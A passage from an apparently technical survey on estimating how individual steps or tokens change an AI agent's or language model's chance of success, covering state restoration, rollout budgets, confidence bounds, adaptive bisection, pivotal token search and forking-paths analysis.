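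Without such restrictions, saving processes can be difficult. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (2025) notes that the standard tool for saving a container's processes cannot guarantee consistent copies of shared memory or the channels between processes. It offers replay in a fresh container as the alternative.

Saving too little of an agent's state can erase the progress a researcher wants to measure. Graviet and Shah (2026), in *Returning to Development States*, built a task in which part of the agent's progress was in a database outside the code repository. When they restarted agents from an intermediate point with only the code changes restored, none of five attempts succeeded, the same as from a clean start. When they restored a full snapshot from the same point, four of five succeeded. Graviet works for Daytona,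 which makes the snapshot system they used, and Graviet and Shah designed the task to need it. On another of their tasks, restoring the code changes alone was enough.

### The agent's side of the state

The state at any point in a run includes the agent's memory of its earlier work as well as the machine. Graviet and Shah gave each restored machine to an agent without that memory. In one run they inspected, this agent used about 190,000 tokens over 26 steps, while a successful attempt from scratch used about 90,000 over 11. Their one failure from a full snapshot had a similar cause. The database was intact, but the new agent declared the task finished without applying the last change. These results measure how well a new agent can take over, and they may greatly understate the original agent's prefix value.

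Adding information causes the opposite error. Liu and colleagues restart failed runs to collect successful examples for training. They begin each continuation with an action that the same model wrote after reading the failed run and its test results. With one OpenAI model on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks, this approach solved 85.8% of tasks, compared with 49.6% without the added action. Such help is useful for training, but a single added turn can greatly distort an estimate of the prefix's value.

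Even the agent's history can be incomplete. Many scaffolds compact a long conversation by replacing older messages with a summary. Restarting from a later step requires the exact text the model had at that step, including the summary, rather than the full transcript. He et al. treat dropped context as unobserved state that invalidates the measurement, and confirmed that none of their runs had been compacted. Reasoning that the model provider hides creates the same problem. Shen et al. ran their agent with thinking mode off, so there was no separate reasoning to restore.

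Some experiments replace a recorded action with one the agent might plausibly have taken instead. The researcher must then execute the new action and give the agent its real output, as He and colleagues do. If the calendar agent opens the formatting file instead of editing the date-reading file, it must see what the formatting file contains. Invented contents might point to the bug or hide it, and the continuations would then measure the effect of those contents. Recorded observations from later steps no longer apply.

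### Remaining or full budget

A value drop combines the effect of the step itself with the cost of a shrinking budget. To separate them, let $V_b(h)$ be the chance of success from prefix $h$ with $b$ steps left, and let $b=B-t+1$ be the number left before step $t$. Then

$$\Delta_t=\big[V_b(h_{t-1})-V_b(h_t)\big]+\big[V_b(h_t)-V_{b-1}(h_t)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the step if the number of steps left stayed the same, and the second is the effect of having one fewer step left. Suppose an agent with eight steps left has a 0.60 chance of success and reads an irrelevant file. Its chance would still be 0.60 if it had eight steps left, but it now has seven and its chance is 0.52, so the whole drop of 0.08 comes from having one fewer step.

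In the main experiment by Shen and colleagues, 31% of continuations ran out of steps. The share was 62% for runs that had originally hit the 100-step limit and 6% for the others. They measured ten trajectories again, giving each continuation the full 100 steps from its restart point. The estimated decisive step stayed within three steps of its earlier position in six trajectories and moved later in the other four, in one case from step 71 to step 100. With a weaker agent, whose continuations ran out of steps 58% of the time, the estimated step moved later in all ten.

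The remaining budget is right for testing whether the agent could still have finished the run. A full budget is better for testing whether the agent had damaged its work beyond repair, but the sum rule for value drops is then no longer guaranteed to hold. A run that failed by reaching the 100-step limit would get another 100 steps, so its final value might no longer be zero.

### Services outside the machine

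A local snapshot cannot restore anything held on someone else's computer. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that corrects a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Restoring the local files removes the report but leaves the database altered. The paper's system records how to reverse each supported change, for instance by keeping the original database rows, and applies these reversals when the agent returns to an earlier point.

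This works only for actions that can be reversed, which excludes sending an email. Continuations that run at the same time would also alter the same database unless each has its own copy. Live websites can change on their own, leaving the agent with old pages in its history and new ones in its browser. Saved copies help only until the agent requests a page that wasn't saved. Shen and colleagues block all network access, which makes runs easier to reproduce but excludes tasks that need the internet.

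### Scoring the continuations

Different continuations often produce the same fix, so Shen and colleagues test each distinct fix once and reuse the result. This avoided a third of the evaluations in their original 1,200 runs. Reusing results is risky when a test is flaky, meaning it can pass or fail on identical code. If 8 of 20 continuations submit the same fix, one wrong result shifts the estimate by 0.40, and further continuations may repeat the error instead of averaging it out.

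To guard against this, they retested a random 10% of distinct fixes. They found no disagreements in 46 retests, which is reassuring but still compatible with an error rate of about 6%. They had planned to test everything twice if the rate reached 3%.

Discarding crashed continuations can also bias the estimated value. Shen and colleagues drew new samples to replace 178 continuations in which the system had killed a process, often for using too much memory. Most came from one task where the wrong fix an agent would naturally try creates an endless loop. Discarding those attempts removes failures, so it can only raise the estimate.

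### Simulators

Restarting is easiest in a simulator, where a program can save every position and velocity as well as the agent's state. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues did this in *RESCUE* (2026) for simulated robot arms controlled by neural networks. They saved a snapshot every 8 or 10 steps and ran more than 128,000 continuations. In all 3,000 test replays, the robot's joints followed the recorded path exactly.

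Even so, a stricter test found an error. With all added randomness switched off, each continuation should have ended exactly like the original run, but some did not. On tasks with simulated sensor noise, the restored robots did not receive the same observations as the originals. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues corrected the program and reran the affected continuations.

One of the researchers' two policies was deterministic, so restarting it with a new random seed would have produced the same continuation every time. The researchers added small random disturbances to the arm's movements to vary the outcomes. The resulting success rates are for the policy with those disturbances, not the policy as it normally runs.

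The budget rule mattered here too. In an auxiliary test with the other policy, they replaced the time remaining with a fresh budget equal to the length of a typical successful run, which changed the labels of 29 of 55 failed episodes. They ran this test before correcting the observation error, so it shows that the labels are sensitive to the budget but doesn't reliably measure how much.

### A checklist

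1. With randomness switched off, where that is possible, a restored run should reproduce the rest of the original, including what the agent observes.

2. The results should state how many runs and continuations dropped out, and of what kinds.

3. Continuations from step zero must reproduce the ordinary pass rate. Shen and colleagues tested this on five trajectories, with eight continuations each, and found no significant difference from the original runs. The test was weak, since even 0 successes against 4 out of 8 would have passed. Pooling the five gives 14 successes in 40 continuations against 18 in 40 original runs. A mismatch can also come from luck in the original runs. On one Django bug, 2 of 8 original runs succeeded, but continuations from step zero put the value at about 0.06, and all 24 new runs from scratch failed.

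4. Repeated measurements of one prefix must agree within sampling error. Shen and colleagues measured 30 prefixes twice, with eight continuations each time. The two estimates were identical for 21 prefixes, and the largest gap was 0.38. But in 15 of those 21 cases neither sample contained a success, and agreement is easy when a run is already lost. Prefixes with intermediate values give a better test.

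## How many rollouts are needed

Even when a researcher restores a prefix perfectly, a few rollouts give only a rough estimate of its value. Each rollout either succeeds or fails, so if the rollouts are independent, the number of successes varies like the number of heads from a biased coin. For a prefix value $p$ and $K$ rollouts, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the estimate, is

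$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

At $p=0.5$ the standard error is 0.18 with 8 rollouts and 0.09 with 32. Halving the error always takes four times as many rollouts. The error is smaller when $p$ is near 0 or 1. For example, at $p=0.05$ it is 0.08 with 8 rollouts.

### Detecting a drop

A value drop is the difference between two estimates, and both are noisy. With 8 rollouts on each side of a step and values near 0.5, the standard error of the drop is 0.25. The number of rollouts needed on each side to detect a fall from $p_1$ to $p_2$ is roughly

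$$K\approx\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% when the value has not fallen, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real fall of this size.

| Value before the step | Value after the step | Rollouts on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.20 | 12 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 46 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 71 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 1,230 |

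The first row is the bad edit in the calendar run. The formula somewhat underestimates the number of rollouts needed when samples are that small, but a drop of 0.45 clearly takes few rollouts to detect. A drop of 0.05 takes about a hundred times as many.

This makes gradual failures very hard to trace. Suppose an agent's chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0 in ten equal steps. Ten rollouts from the first prefix and ten from the last would usually show that the chance had fallen somewhere in between. Detecting each of the ten drops separately would take more than 9,000 rollouts.

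Graf and Thuot (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multiple Change Point Identification under Bandit Feedback*, prove a similar result for any noisy curve that is flat between sudden jumps. The number of samples needed to locate a jump grows with one over its size squared. Detecting that a jump exists also takes more samples when jumps are close together. For jumps of equal size, halving the distance between them doubles the number of samples needed for detection.

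### Certifying a point of no return

The textbook 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is inaccurate with so few rollouts. If all 8 rollouts fail, the estimated standard error is zero, and the interval implies that success is impossible. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show that this interval contains the true value much less reliably than the stated 95%. For small samples, they recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval.

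The Wilson interval contains every value of $p$ that is compatible with the results, using the standard error at $p$ instead of the one at the estimate $\hat p$. Its two ends are

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2K}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{K}+\dfrac{z^2}{4K^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{K}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval and 1.645 for a one-sided bound. The 13 successes in 20 continuations from the calendar example give an interval from 0.43 to 0.82.

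Shen and colleagues certify a point of no return when the one-sided upper bound on a prefix's value is below 0.15. With no successes, the bound simplifies to $z^2/(K+z^2)$, which is 0.10 for 24 rollouts, so the prefix passes. One success in 24 raises the bound to 0.17 (the paper prints 0.19), and the prefix fails with either value. With one success, a prefix would need 28 rollouts to pass.

An exact calculation is slightly stricter than the Wilson bound. If the value is $p$, all $K$ rollouts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. *REIN* (2026), a paper on training language models to abstain from unreliable answers, uses this to derive the upper bound $1-0.05^{1/K}$. The bound is 0.31 after 8 failures, 0.17 after 16, 0.12 after 24 and 0.09 after 32. Both methods certify the prefix after 24 failures. After 16, the Wilson bound is just under 0.15 and the exact bound is above it.

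Certification reduces the risk of writing off a run too early, but it often means writing it off late. If a prefix has a true value of 0.15, all 24 rollouts will fail only 2% of the time. But a prefix with a value of 0.05, well below the threshold, is certified only 29% of the time. The certified step can therefore come well after the step where the value actually fell below the threshold. The 95% confidence also applies to each prefix separately, so a search that checks many prefixes is more likely to certify at least one by mistake.

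In four of the 47 failed runs that Shen and colleagues measured, the largest estimated drop in the agent's chance of success came after the certified point of no return. In one of them, the published figures imply a drop of about 0.21 at step 98, although the chance of success at step 76 had been certified as below 0.15. Either the agent's chances recovered in between or one of the two estimates is wrong.

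Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues had the opposite aim, which was to find the last point at which a robot could still recover. They ran 4 rollouts from each checkpoint and raised this to 16 where the result was close. A checkpoint counted as recoverable if the lower quartile of a Jeffreys estimate was at least 0.5, so two successes out of four were not enough. This standard is much looser than 95% confidence, but it stops a couple of lucky rollouts from deciding the result.

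Finding exactly where the value crosses a threshold is harder than certifying a prefix whose value is almost zero. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, study this problem for success probabilities that only move in one direction. To find a crossing of $\tau$ to within $\varepsilon$ among $n$ positions, the main term in the cost is

$$\frac{2\tau(1-\tau)}{\varepsilon^2}\ln n$$

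The formula gives about 470 rollouts for a 100-step run with a threshold of 0.15 and a tolerance of 0.05, but it is only a rough guide for so few positions. Certification takes fewer rollouts because the value in many failed runs quickly falls to near zero, where 24 failures in a row are likely.

### Why the largest drop is overstated

The power calculation assumes that the researcher chose the step before seeing any results. Choosing the step with the largest estimated drop biases that estimate upward. Suppose an agent's chance of success stays at exactly 0.5 across 20 prefixes, and a researcher runs 8 rollouts from each. The largest estimated drop among the 19 pairs of neighbouring prefixes will average about 0.45 by chance alone. A real drop selected this way will usually be overestimated too. The bias is larger when a search compares thousands of action sequences.

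More rollouts reduce the bias without removing it. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran 64 rollouts from every token (a word or part of a word) in language models' solutions to mathematics problems. They flagged a token if the estimated drop in value exceeded 0.1 plus 1.645 standard errors, a threshold that is never below 0.18. Even so, a solution whose true value stayed at 0.5 for 500 tokens would produce one or two false flags.

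They then remeasured the first flagged drop in each solution with fresh rollouts. Averaging their figures over all seven models gives a drop of 0.23 for the 242 solutions with wrong answers and 0.11 for the 116 with right answers. Every flagged drop had originally measured at least 0.18, so the 0.11 average shows that luck had inflated many of them. For one model's nine correct solutions on a set of competition problems, the average was 0.01.

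The estimate of the drop is unbiased only if the fresh rollouts are analysed on their own. Shen and colleagues add 24 new rollouts to the 8 that made the step look interesting, which saves rollouts but keeps part of the bias. If the real drop is 0.20 and the first 8 rollouts on each side gave an estimate of 0.50, the combined estimate will average 0.275, while the 24 new ones alone would average 0.20.

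### What a monotone fit corrects and hides

Another remedy is to assume that a failed run's chance of success never rises. A monotone fit finds the non-increasing curve closest to the estimates, giving more weight to prefixes with more rollouts. Wherever the estimates rise, it replaces them with their average.

Suppose four prefixes have estimates of 0.50, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.125, from 8 rollouts each. The fit averages the middle two, giving 0.50, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.125. This reduces the largest drop from 0.375 to 0.25 and the total of all drops from 0.625 to 0.375, which is the difference between the first and last estimates.

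Researchers need the total drop to judge whether one step caused most of the loss. Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if its largest drop accounts for at least half of the total, and an erosion otherwise. In noisy data, false drops inflate the total and make cliffs look like erosions. On 2,000 artificial curves with known shapes, the monotone fit classified 92% correctly, compared with 49% for the raw estimates.

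But an agent can recover from a mistake, and the monotone fit flattens real recoveries along with false ones. In one attempt to fix a Django bug, 2 of 8 rollouts succeeded from step 60 and all 8 succeeded from step 70, but the fit shows no rise between those steps. The fit can also shrink or erase a real drop that follows a recovery.

Shen and colleagues found rises of at least 0.25 between neighbouring estimates in 33 of the 47 curves, but counted only two as genuine because the 95% intervals overlapped in all the others. With 8 rollouts on each side, an intermediate recovery would rarely pass this test, so the true number could be considerably higher. Plotting the raw estimates next to the fit at least shows where a recovery is possible.

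### An adaptive schedule

Running 32 rollouts from every step would spend most of them on stretches where little happens. *Change-point estimation under adaptive sampling* (2009) describes a more economical approach, which is to use part of a fixed budget for a first estimate and then sample near it. Shen and colleagues apply this idea to agents in four stages:

1. **Screen.** Run 8 rollouts from each anchor. The anchors are the prefixes, five or ten steps apart, that the researchers had already saved as container images.
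2. **Bisect.** Take up to three pairs of neighbouring anchors between which the estimate falls by at least 0.25. Run 8 rollouts from the midpoint of each pair, continue in the half with the larger drop, and repeat until the drop is between two consecutive steps.
3. **Confirm.** Raise the total to 32 rollouts on both sides of the largest drop. If a second drop of at least 0.25 remains, do the same there.
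4. **Certify.** Go to the first anchor with no successes and raise it to 24 rollouts. If it passes, bisect backwards to find the earliest step that also passes. If not, try the next anchor with no successes.

Screening takes 111 rollouts on average, bisection 35, confirmation 72 and certification 58, for a total of 276. Shen and colleagues used another 55 per curve to measure steps that other language models had labelled as the first mistake. This brought the average to 331, and the range was 200 to 496.

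Bisection is unreliable with only 8 rollouts. Suppose the value falls from 0.5 to 0.3 at a single step, and the researcher already knows both values. With 8 rollouts from the midpoint, the researcher will pick the wrong half about 19% of the time if the midpoint lies after the fall, and about 36% of the time if it lies before. Narrowing a five-step interval to one step takes two or three such choices.

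Confirmation also often changed which step had the largest drop. Only 13 of the 47 decisive steps ended up with at least 32 rollouts on both sides. In the other runs, the drop chosen for confirmation shrank, and an unconfirmed drop that had been smaller became the largest.

### How often it finds the decisive step

To test the schedule, Shen and colleagues treated the 47 fitted curves as the truth. They simulated rollout results from each curve and ran the schedule on them 20 times, without the label probes. They also tested versions with fewer rollouts. The last column gives the average share of the true drop that lay within ten steps of the estimated drop.

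| Schedule | Rollouts per curve | Exact decisive step | Within three steps | Share of drop captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four stages | 276 | 28% | 47% | 0.44 |
| Fewer anchors | 230 | 28% | 50% | 0.45 |
| Screening with 4 rollouts instead of 8 | 203 | 16% | 34% | 0.30 |
| Screening and bisection only | 147 | 16% | 34% | 0.30 |

The full schedule found the exact step in 39% of cliff simulations and 22% of erosion simulations. Placing the anchors further apart saved 46 rollouts per curve without reducing accuracy.

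These results are much worse than those on the artificial curves, where the schedule came within one step of the right answer for 94% of cliffs with a drop of at least 0.4. Most real failures don't have such a large drop. The median is about 0.18, calculated by multiplying each run's starting value by the share of the loss in its largest drop. This is below the 0.25 that triggers bisection, and 32 rollouts on each side detect a slightly larger drop, from 0.5 to 0.3, only about half the time.

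The simulation may also overstate the schedule's accuracy. It measures how often the schedule recovers the largest drop in a fitted curve, and that drop may be in the wrong place. One run of this schedule is therefore not enough to show that an agent lost a task at exactly step 23, a claim that needs much more evidence than saying it lost most of its chance somewhere between steps 15 and 30.

### Borrowing rollouts from neighbouring prefixes

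If the value hardly changes between two prefixes, rollouts from one are also informative about the other. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) use this in *Forking Fast* to estimate whole curves from fewer samples. They studied two 8-billion-parameter language models on 100 multiple-choice questions. They tracked the probability of each possible answer as the model wrote out its reasoning, rather than a single chance of success.

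One study sampled 200 continuations from every possible next token with a probability of at least 5%. It did this at every token for a Llama model and at every sentence for a DeepSeek reasoning model, generating 1.77 billion tokens in total. For two questions, it used 1,000 samples instead of 200.

They first tested whether the jumps in these curves came from sampling noise. They divided the 1,000 samples into separate groups and compared the groups' answer distributions. If the differences are multinomial noise, which is binomial noise with more than two outcomes, they should shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{S}$, where $S$ is the number of samples in a group. On a log-log plot, this gives a line with a slope of −0.5, and the measured slope was −0.49. The differences were also within 2% of the size that simulated multinomial noise produced.

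Independent samples from a fixed model have to behave this way, so the test mainly confirms that the samples were independent. The more informative result is that, with many samples, the curves became smooth except at a few "forking points" where the distribution changed suddenly. Most jumps in a curve drawn from 20 samples are therefore noise.

This may also help explain a result from Ko and colleagues. When they compared values only at the ends of four-token chunks, they found just 41% of the tokens they had flagged before. They attribute this to recoveries within a chunk, but some of the missing drops in value were probably never real.

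The smoothing method of Bigelow and colleagues first splits the text into segments at the apparent forks, using change-point detection. Within each segment, it averages the answer counts from neighbouring positions, giving nearer ones more weight. It chooses the settings that best predict samples left out of the fit. The table shows how many times more samples the raw estimates would need to be as accurate as the smoothed ones.

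| Samples per continuation point | Llama, every token | Llama, every fourth token | DeepSeek, by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 30 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

With smoothing, 5 samples at every token give the same accuracy as about 110 without it. Smoothing helps most when samples are few and close together, and it barely helps with 100 samples per token.

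These are averages over whole curves, which are mostly flat. Smoothing still helps near forks where the distribution changes by at least 0.10, but the advantage is gone at 0.15, and at 0.20 the smoothed estimates are slightly worse than the raw ones. Smoothing therefore helps least with the large changes that matter most when looking for pivotal steps. Wide spacing between sampled tokens also increases the error near forks. With 30 samples, that error rises from 0.067 when sampling every fourth token to 0.159 when sampling every sixteenth, where the method effectively misses the fork.

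The uncertainty estimates are also unreliable. On the two questions used to develop the method, its 90% intervals contained the observed values only 48% to 64% of the time. Bigelow and colleagues recommend using the smoothed estimates without the intervals, so the method cannot be used to confirm a point of no return. It is better suited to finding promising regions to test with fresh rollouts.

Nobody has yet shown that the savings carry over to agents. A page of reasoning has hundreds of tokens to borrow information from, while Shen and colleagues measured an average of 24 prefixes per run. A single command can also change an agent's situation more than a single token usually changes an argument.

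### Budgets for three aims

With the same number of rollouts, early prefixes take more compute to measure than late ones because their continuations are longer. Sampling $K$ rollouts from every token of a $T$-token text generates about $KT^2/2$ tokens, so doubling the text's length quadruples the total. At 64 rollouts per token, a 500-token solution requires 8 million tokens. Ko and colleagues used 4,047 GPU-hours to measure 1,610 solutions.

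The budgets below are for one failed agent run of about 60 to 75 steps. They combine the average usage reported by Shen and colleagues with the power calculation above. Confirming a drop of about 0.2 takes 71 fresh rollouts on each side.

| Aim | Rollouts | What they provide |
|---|---|---|
| One decisive step, with a drop of 0.4 or more | About 220 to screen, bisect and confirm | Usually the right step or one next to it |
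| One decisive step, with a drop of about 0.2 | About 290 to screen, bisect and confirm | An 80% chance of confirming the drop if the search has found the right step |
| A point of no return | About 170 to screen and certify | A step where the chance of success is below 0.15, with 95% confidence for each prefix tested |
| A rough curve | About 280 for all four stages | The general shape, with standard errors of up to 0.18 at most prefixes |
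| A curve with every step measured | 1,920 for 60 steps, at 32 rollouts each | A standard error of at most 0.09 at every prefix, still too large to detect small drops |

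## Pivotal token search

An agent run may have sixty steps to measure, but one answer to a mathematics question can have a thousand tokens. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) introduced pivotal token search, which finds pivotal tokens without measuring most of the tokens in an answer. A pivotal token is one that raises or lowers the prefix value by at least a chosen threshold. Microsoft used the method to make training data for phi-4, its language model with 14 billion parameters.

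### How the search works

The search needs one complete answer from the model and a way to check whether an answer is correct. It then works as follows:

1. Find the prefix value at both ends of the answer. At the start, this takes rollouts. At the end, it is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
2. If the two values differ by less than the threshold, stop.
3. If they differ by at least the threshold and only one token lies between them, record that token as pivotal.
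4. Otherwise, split the segment in two, estimate the value at the split, and repeat from step 2 for each part.

Suppose an answer has 1,024 tokens, its value changes at only one of them, and the search halves each segment. The search measures the value at both ends, then once more for each halving. Ten halvings narrow 1,024 tokens to one, so the search needs 12 values, while measuring every prefix would take 1,025. At 64 rollouts per value, that is 768 rollouts instead of 65,600. Even with five large jumps in the same direction, the search would need at most 44 values.

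### Which tokens are pivotal

To illustrate the idea, Abdin and colleagues estimated the chance of success after every token of one GPT-4o answer to a competition mathematics problem, using 529 completions per token. The chance started at 0.31, and they marked every token that changed it by at least 0.2. The word "negative" made success likely, and the token "(a)" later lowered the chance again. The standard error with 529 completions is at most 0.022, so these changes are far too large to be noise.

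The pivotal tokens were not the least probable ones. The model gave "negative" a probability of 0.31 and "(a)" a probability of 0.12, while other tokens with probabilities below 0.1 had little effect. An unlikely word may only be an unusual way of saying the same thing.

A very likely token, however, can never be pivotal. If a token has probability $q$ and leads to value $V_1$, and the alternatives lead to $V_2$ on average, then the value before it is their weighted average:

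$$V_0=qV_1+(1-q)V_2, \qquad V_1-V_0=(1-q)(V_1-V_2)$$

Since $V_1$ and $V_2$ lie between 0 and 1, the change is at most $1-q$. A token that changes the value by 0.2 must therefore have a probability of 0.8 or less.

This gives a check on the 709 drops that Ko and colleagues flagged in their mathematics solutions. Their percentages for each model imply that about 207 of these drops fell on tokens with a probability above 0.99. The true drop at such a token is at most 0.01, but every flagged drop measured at least 0.18. Unless the restarts changed something else, such as how the text splits into tokens, these 207 drops must be sampling noise.

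A token can be pivotal without being a mistake. In one of phi-4's training examples, the model could clear two fractions by cross-multiplying or by multiplying both sides by each denominator in turn. Both methods are valid, but the model reached the right answer more often when it cross-multiplied. Ko and colleagues describe a solution containing an arithmetic error in which the value fell sharply at two tokens, neither of which was the error.

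### Training on single tokens

Abdin and colleagues turned pivotal tokens into data for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The texts are usually whole answers. In the GPT-4o example, preferring the whole answer would also reward "(a)", the token that lowered the answer's chance of being correct. The reward would be strong, because DPO's training signal is strongest on tokens to which the model assigned low probability.

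Pivotal token search gives a more precise pair. The prompt is the question plus the answer up to the pivotal token, and the two texts are single tokens, one that raises the chance of success and one that lowers it. Abdin and colleagues took both from rollouts they had already run. In one physics problem, the two continuations after "Given" began "the vibrational frequency" and "that the potential interactions".

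They kept only questions that the model answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare when a question is very easy or very hard. The filter also ensures that a search with a threshold of 0.2 always gets past its first comparison, since the probability of success starts between 0.2 and 0.8 and ends at 0 or 1.

The resulting training set had about 250,000 pairs, of which 53% came from multiple-choice questions, 31% from mathematics and 15% from code. A second round of DPO used whole answers graded by GPT-4o. The table shows benchmark scores before DPO, after each round on its own, and after both.

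| Benchmark | Before DPO | Pivotal tokens only | Whole answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 61.9 | 70.0 | 67.2 | 70.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 77.9 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 82.8 |
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
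| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |

The pivotal-token round helped most on tasks that require reasoning, and it accounts for nearly all the improvement on MATH. But the two rounds used different questions as well as different kinds of pairs, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from targeting single tokens. That would require a comparison with a model trained on whole answers to the same questions.

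Ko and colleagues later trained three small models on single-token pairs, grouped by how strongly the model had favoured the harmful token. Training improved accuracy more on pairs where the model had given other tokens substantial probability than on pairs where it had given the harmful token nearly all the probability. In the second group, training changed the harmful token's probability by at most 0.06 percentage points. They conclude that such strong preferences are hard to change, but the bound of $1-q$ suggests a simpler reason for the small gains, that these tokens made almost no difference in the first place.

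### What the search gets wrong

Abdin and colleagues state that the search may miss some pivotal tokens but "only finds pivotal tokens". This is true if the values are exact, because the search records a token only after checking the change in value across it. In practice the values are estimates, so noise can make the search record a token that isn't pivotal.

Suppose the true value is 0.5 both before and after a token, and the threshold is 0.2. With 8 rollouts on each side, the two estimates will differ by at least 0.2 about 45% of the time. With 32 rollouts this falls to 10%, and with 64 to 3%. The search produces fewer of these false differences than a scan of every token because it makes far fewer comparisons, but it can still report a pivotal token where the value declined gradually. If the value falls steadily from 0.6 to 0.3 over 100 tokens, a search with exact values splits the segment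 once, finds a fall of 0.15 in each half, and stops. With noisy estimates, it may keep splitting until it reaches a single token and records it as pivotal. Running fresh rollouts on both sides of each recorded token would catch most of these errors.

The search also misses changes that cancel out. If one token raises the value from 0.5 to 0.8 and a later one lowers it back to 0.5, a segment containing both has the same value at each end. The search stops there, and more rollouts would not help. Changes cannot cancel out if the value only rises or only falls, because the change across a segment is then at least as large as any single change inside it.

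In real solutions, the value can fall sharply and then recover. Ko and colleagues describe a solution in which it fell from 0.69 to 0.34, later fell from 0.44 to 0.16, and then recovered to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and corrected its arithmetic. If a search began just before the first drop and ended after the recovery, the values at its two ends would differ by only 0.11, so it would stop and miss both drops. About a third of the solutions with a flagged drop still ended with the right answer, so large reversals may be common, though some of those drops were noise.

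Bisection can miss two opposite changes that cancel out. Measuring a few evenly spaced prefixes first makes this less likely, because both changes then have to fall between the same pair of neighboring prefixes. Shen and colleagues do this with their anchors before they bisect. But the prefixes have to be fairly close together, since opposite changes can occur within a few tokens of each other.

### Why large jumps must be few

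If a model samples its answer at random, the answer cannot contain many pivotal tokens on average, however long it is. This is because the prefix value is a martingale, meaning that each token may raise or lower it, but the expected change is always zero.

Let $D_t$ be the change in value at token $t$, $p$ the chance of success at the start, and $Y$ the outcome, 1 or 0. The changes add up to $Y-p$, and the average of $(Y-p)^2$ is the variance of a single success or failure, $p(1-p)$. Squaring the sum of the changes gives the squares $D_t^2$ and the products of changes at different tokens. The products average to zero, because whatever has happened so far, the next change is zero on average. This leaves

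$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[D_t^2\big]=p(1-p)$$

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BRIAR*, prove this result for reasoning models. Each token that changes the value by at least $g$ adds at least $g^2$ to the sum. If $N_g$ is the number of such tokens, then

$$\mathbb{E}[N_g]\le\frac{p(1-p)}{g^2}$$

For the GPT-4o problem, with $p=0.31$ and $g=0.2$, the bound is $0.2139/0.04$, or about 5.3.

| Chance of success at the start | Changes of at least 0.1 | Changes of at least 0.2 | Changes of at least 0.3 |
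|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25 | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.31 | 21 | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| 0.05 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

The last row shows why very hard questions are a poor place to search. Its figures also apply to a starting value of 0.95. The limits are on the average number of pivotal tokens per answer, so a single answer can have more. Most have fewer, because many small changes also use up part of the total.

The limit on the average is higher when only failed runs are counted. These make up a fraction $1-p$ of all runs, so their average can be at most $p(1-p)/g^2$ divided by $1-p$, which is $p/g^2$. For the GPT-4o problem, this gives 7.8 instead of 5.3.

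Yang and colleagues use the martingale result to choose where to start rollouts during training. Their method branches mostly from prefixes with values between 0.15 and 0.85, where large changes are still possible. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 48.1% on five reasoning benchmarks, compared with 45.1% for a standard method given the same compute. The method has other new parts, so the choice of prefixes may not explain the whole gain.

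The bound does not cover greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable token. Suppose the value is 0.6, and the next token is either A, with probability 0.6 and value 0.4, or B, with probability 0.4 and value 0.9. These values average to 0.6, as they must, but greedy decoding always picks A, so the value drops by 0.2. If the most probable next token then returns the value to 0.6, and the pattern repeats, every token in the answer is pivotal. Randomly sampled rollouts can still measure the values along a greedy answer, but the number of large jumps is no longer bounded.

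### Forking Paths Analysis

The exhaustive alternative to searching is to measure every token and every plausible replacement for it. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) did this for GPT-3.5, using a method called Forking Paths Analysis. The method started from one answer, typically a greedy one, and sampled 30 completions after every likely next token at each position. A second language model then extracted the final answer from each completion. The later *Forking Fast* also sampled after every likely next token, but took more completions for each.

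The method tracks final answers instead of success, so it works without knowing which answer is right. In a question about an actress born on 19 June 1972, the right answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common until the 35th token, where GPT-3.5 wrote "Mia", the start of a wrong name. Nearly all completions then ended in the wrong answer. If it had written "Robin", the answers would have been completely different. In a word problem, the final answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket or wrote "by".

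Forking Paths Analysis does not miss swings inside a segment, as a method that checks only the segment's ends can. It also shows what would have happened if the model had chosen different tokens. But it takes about a million tokens per answer, so Bigelow and colleagues analysed only about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. Using a statistical test for sudden shifts in the distribution of answers, they found at least one shift in 63% of answers on a task about joining the last letters of names, 43% on general-knowledge questions, 27% on school mathematics and none on a coin-flipping puzzle.

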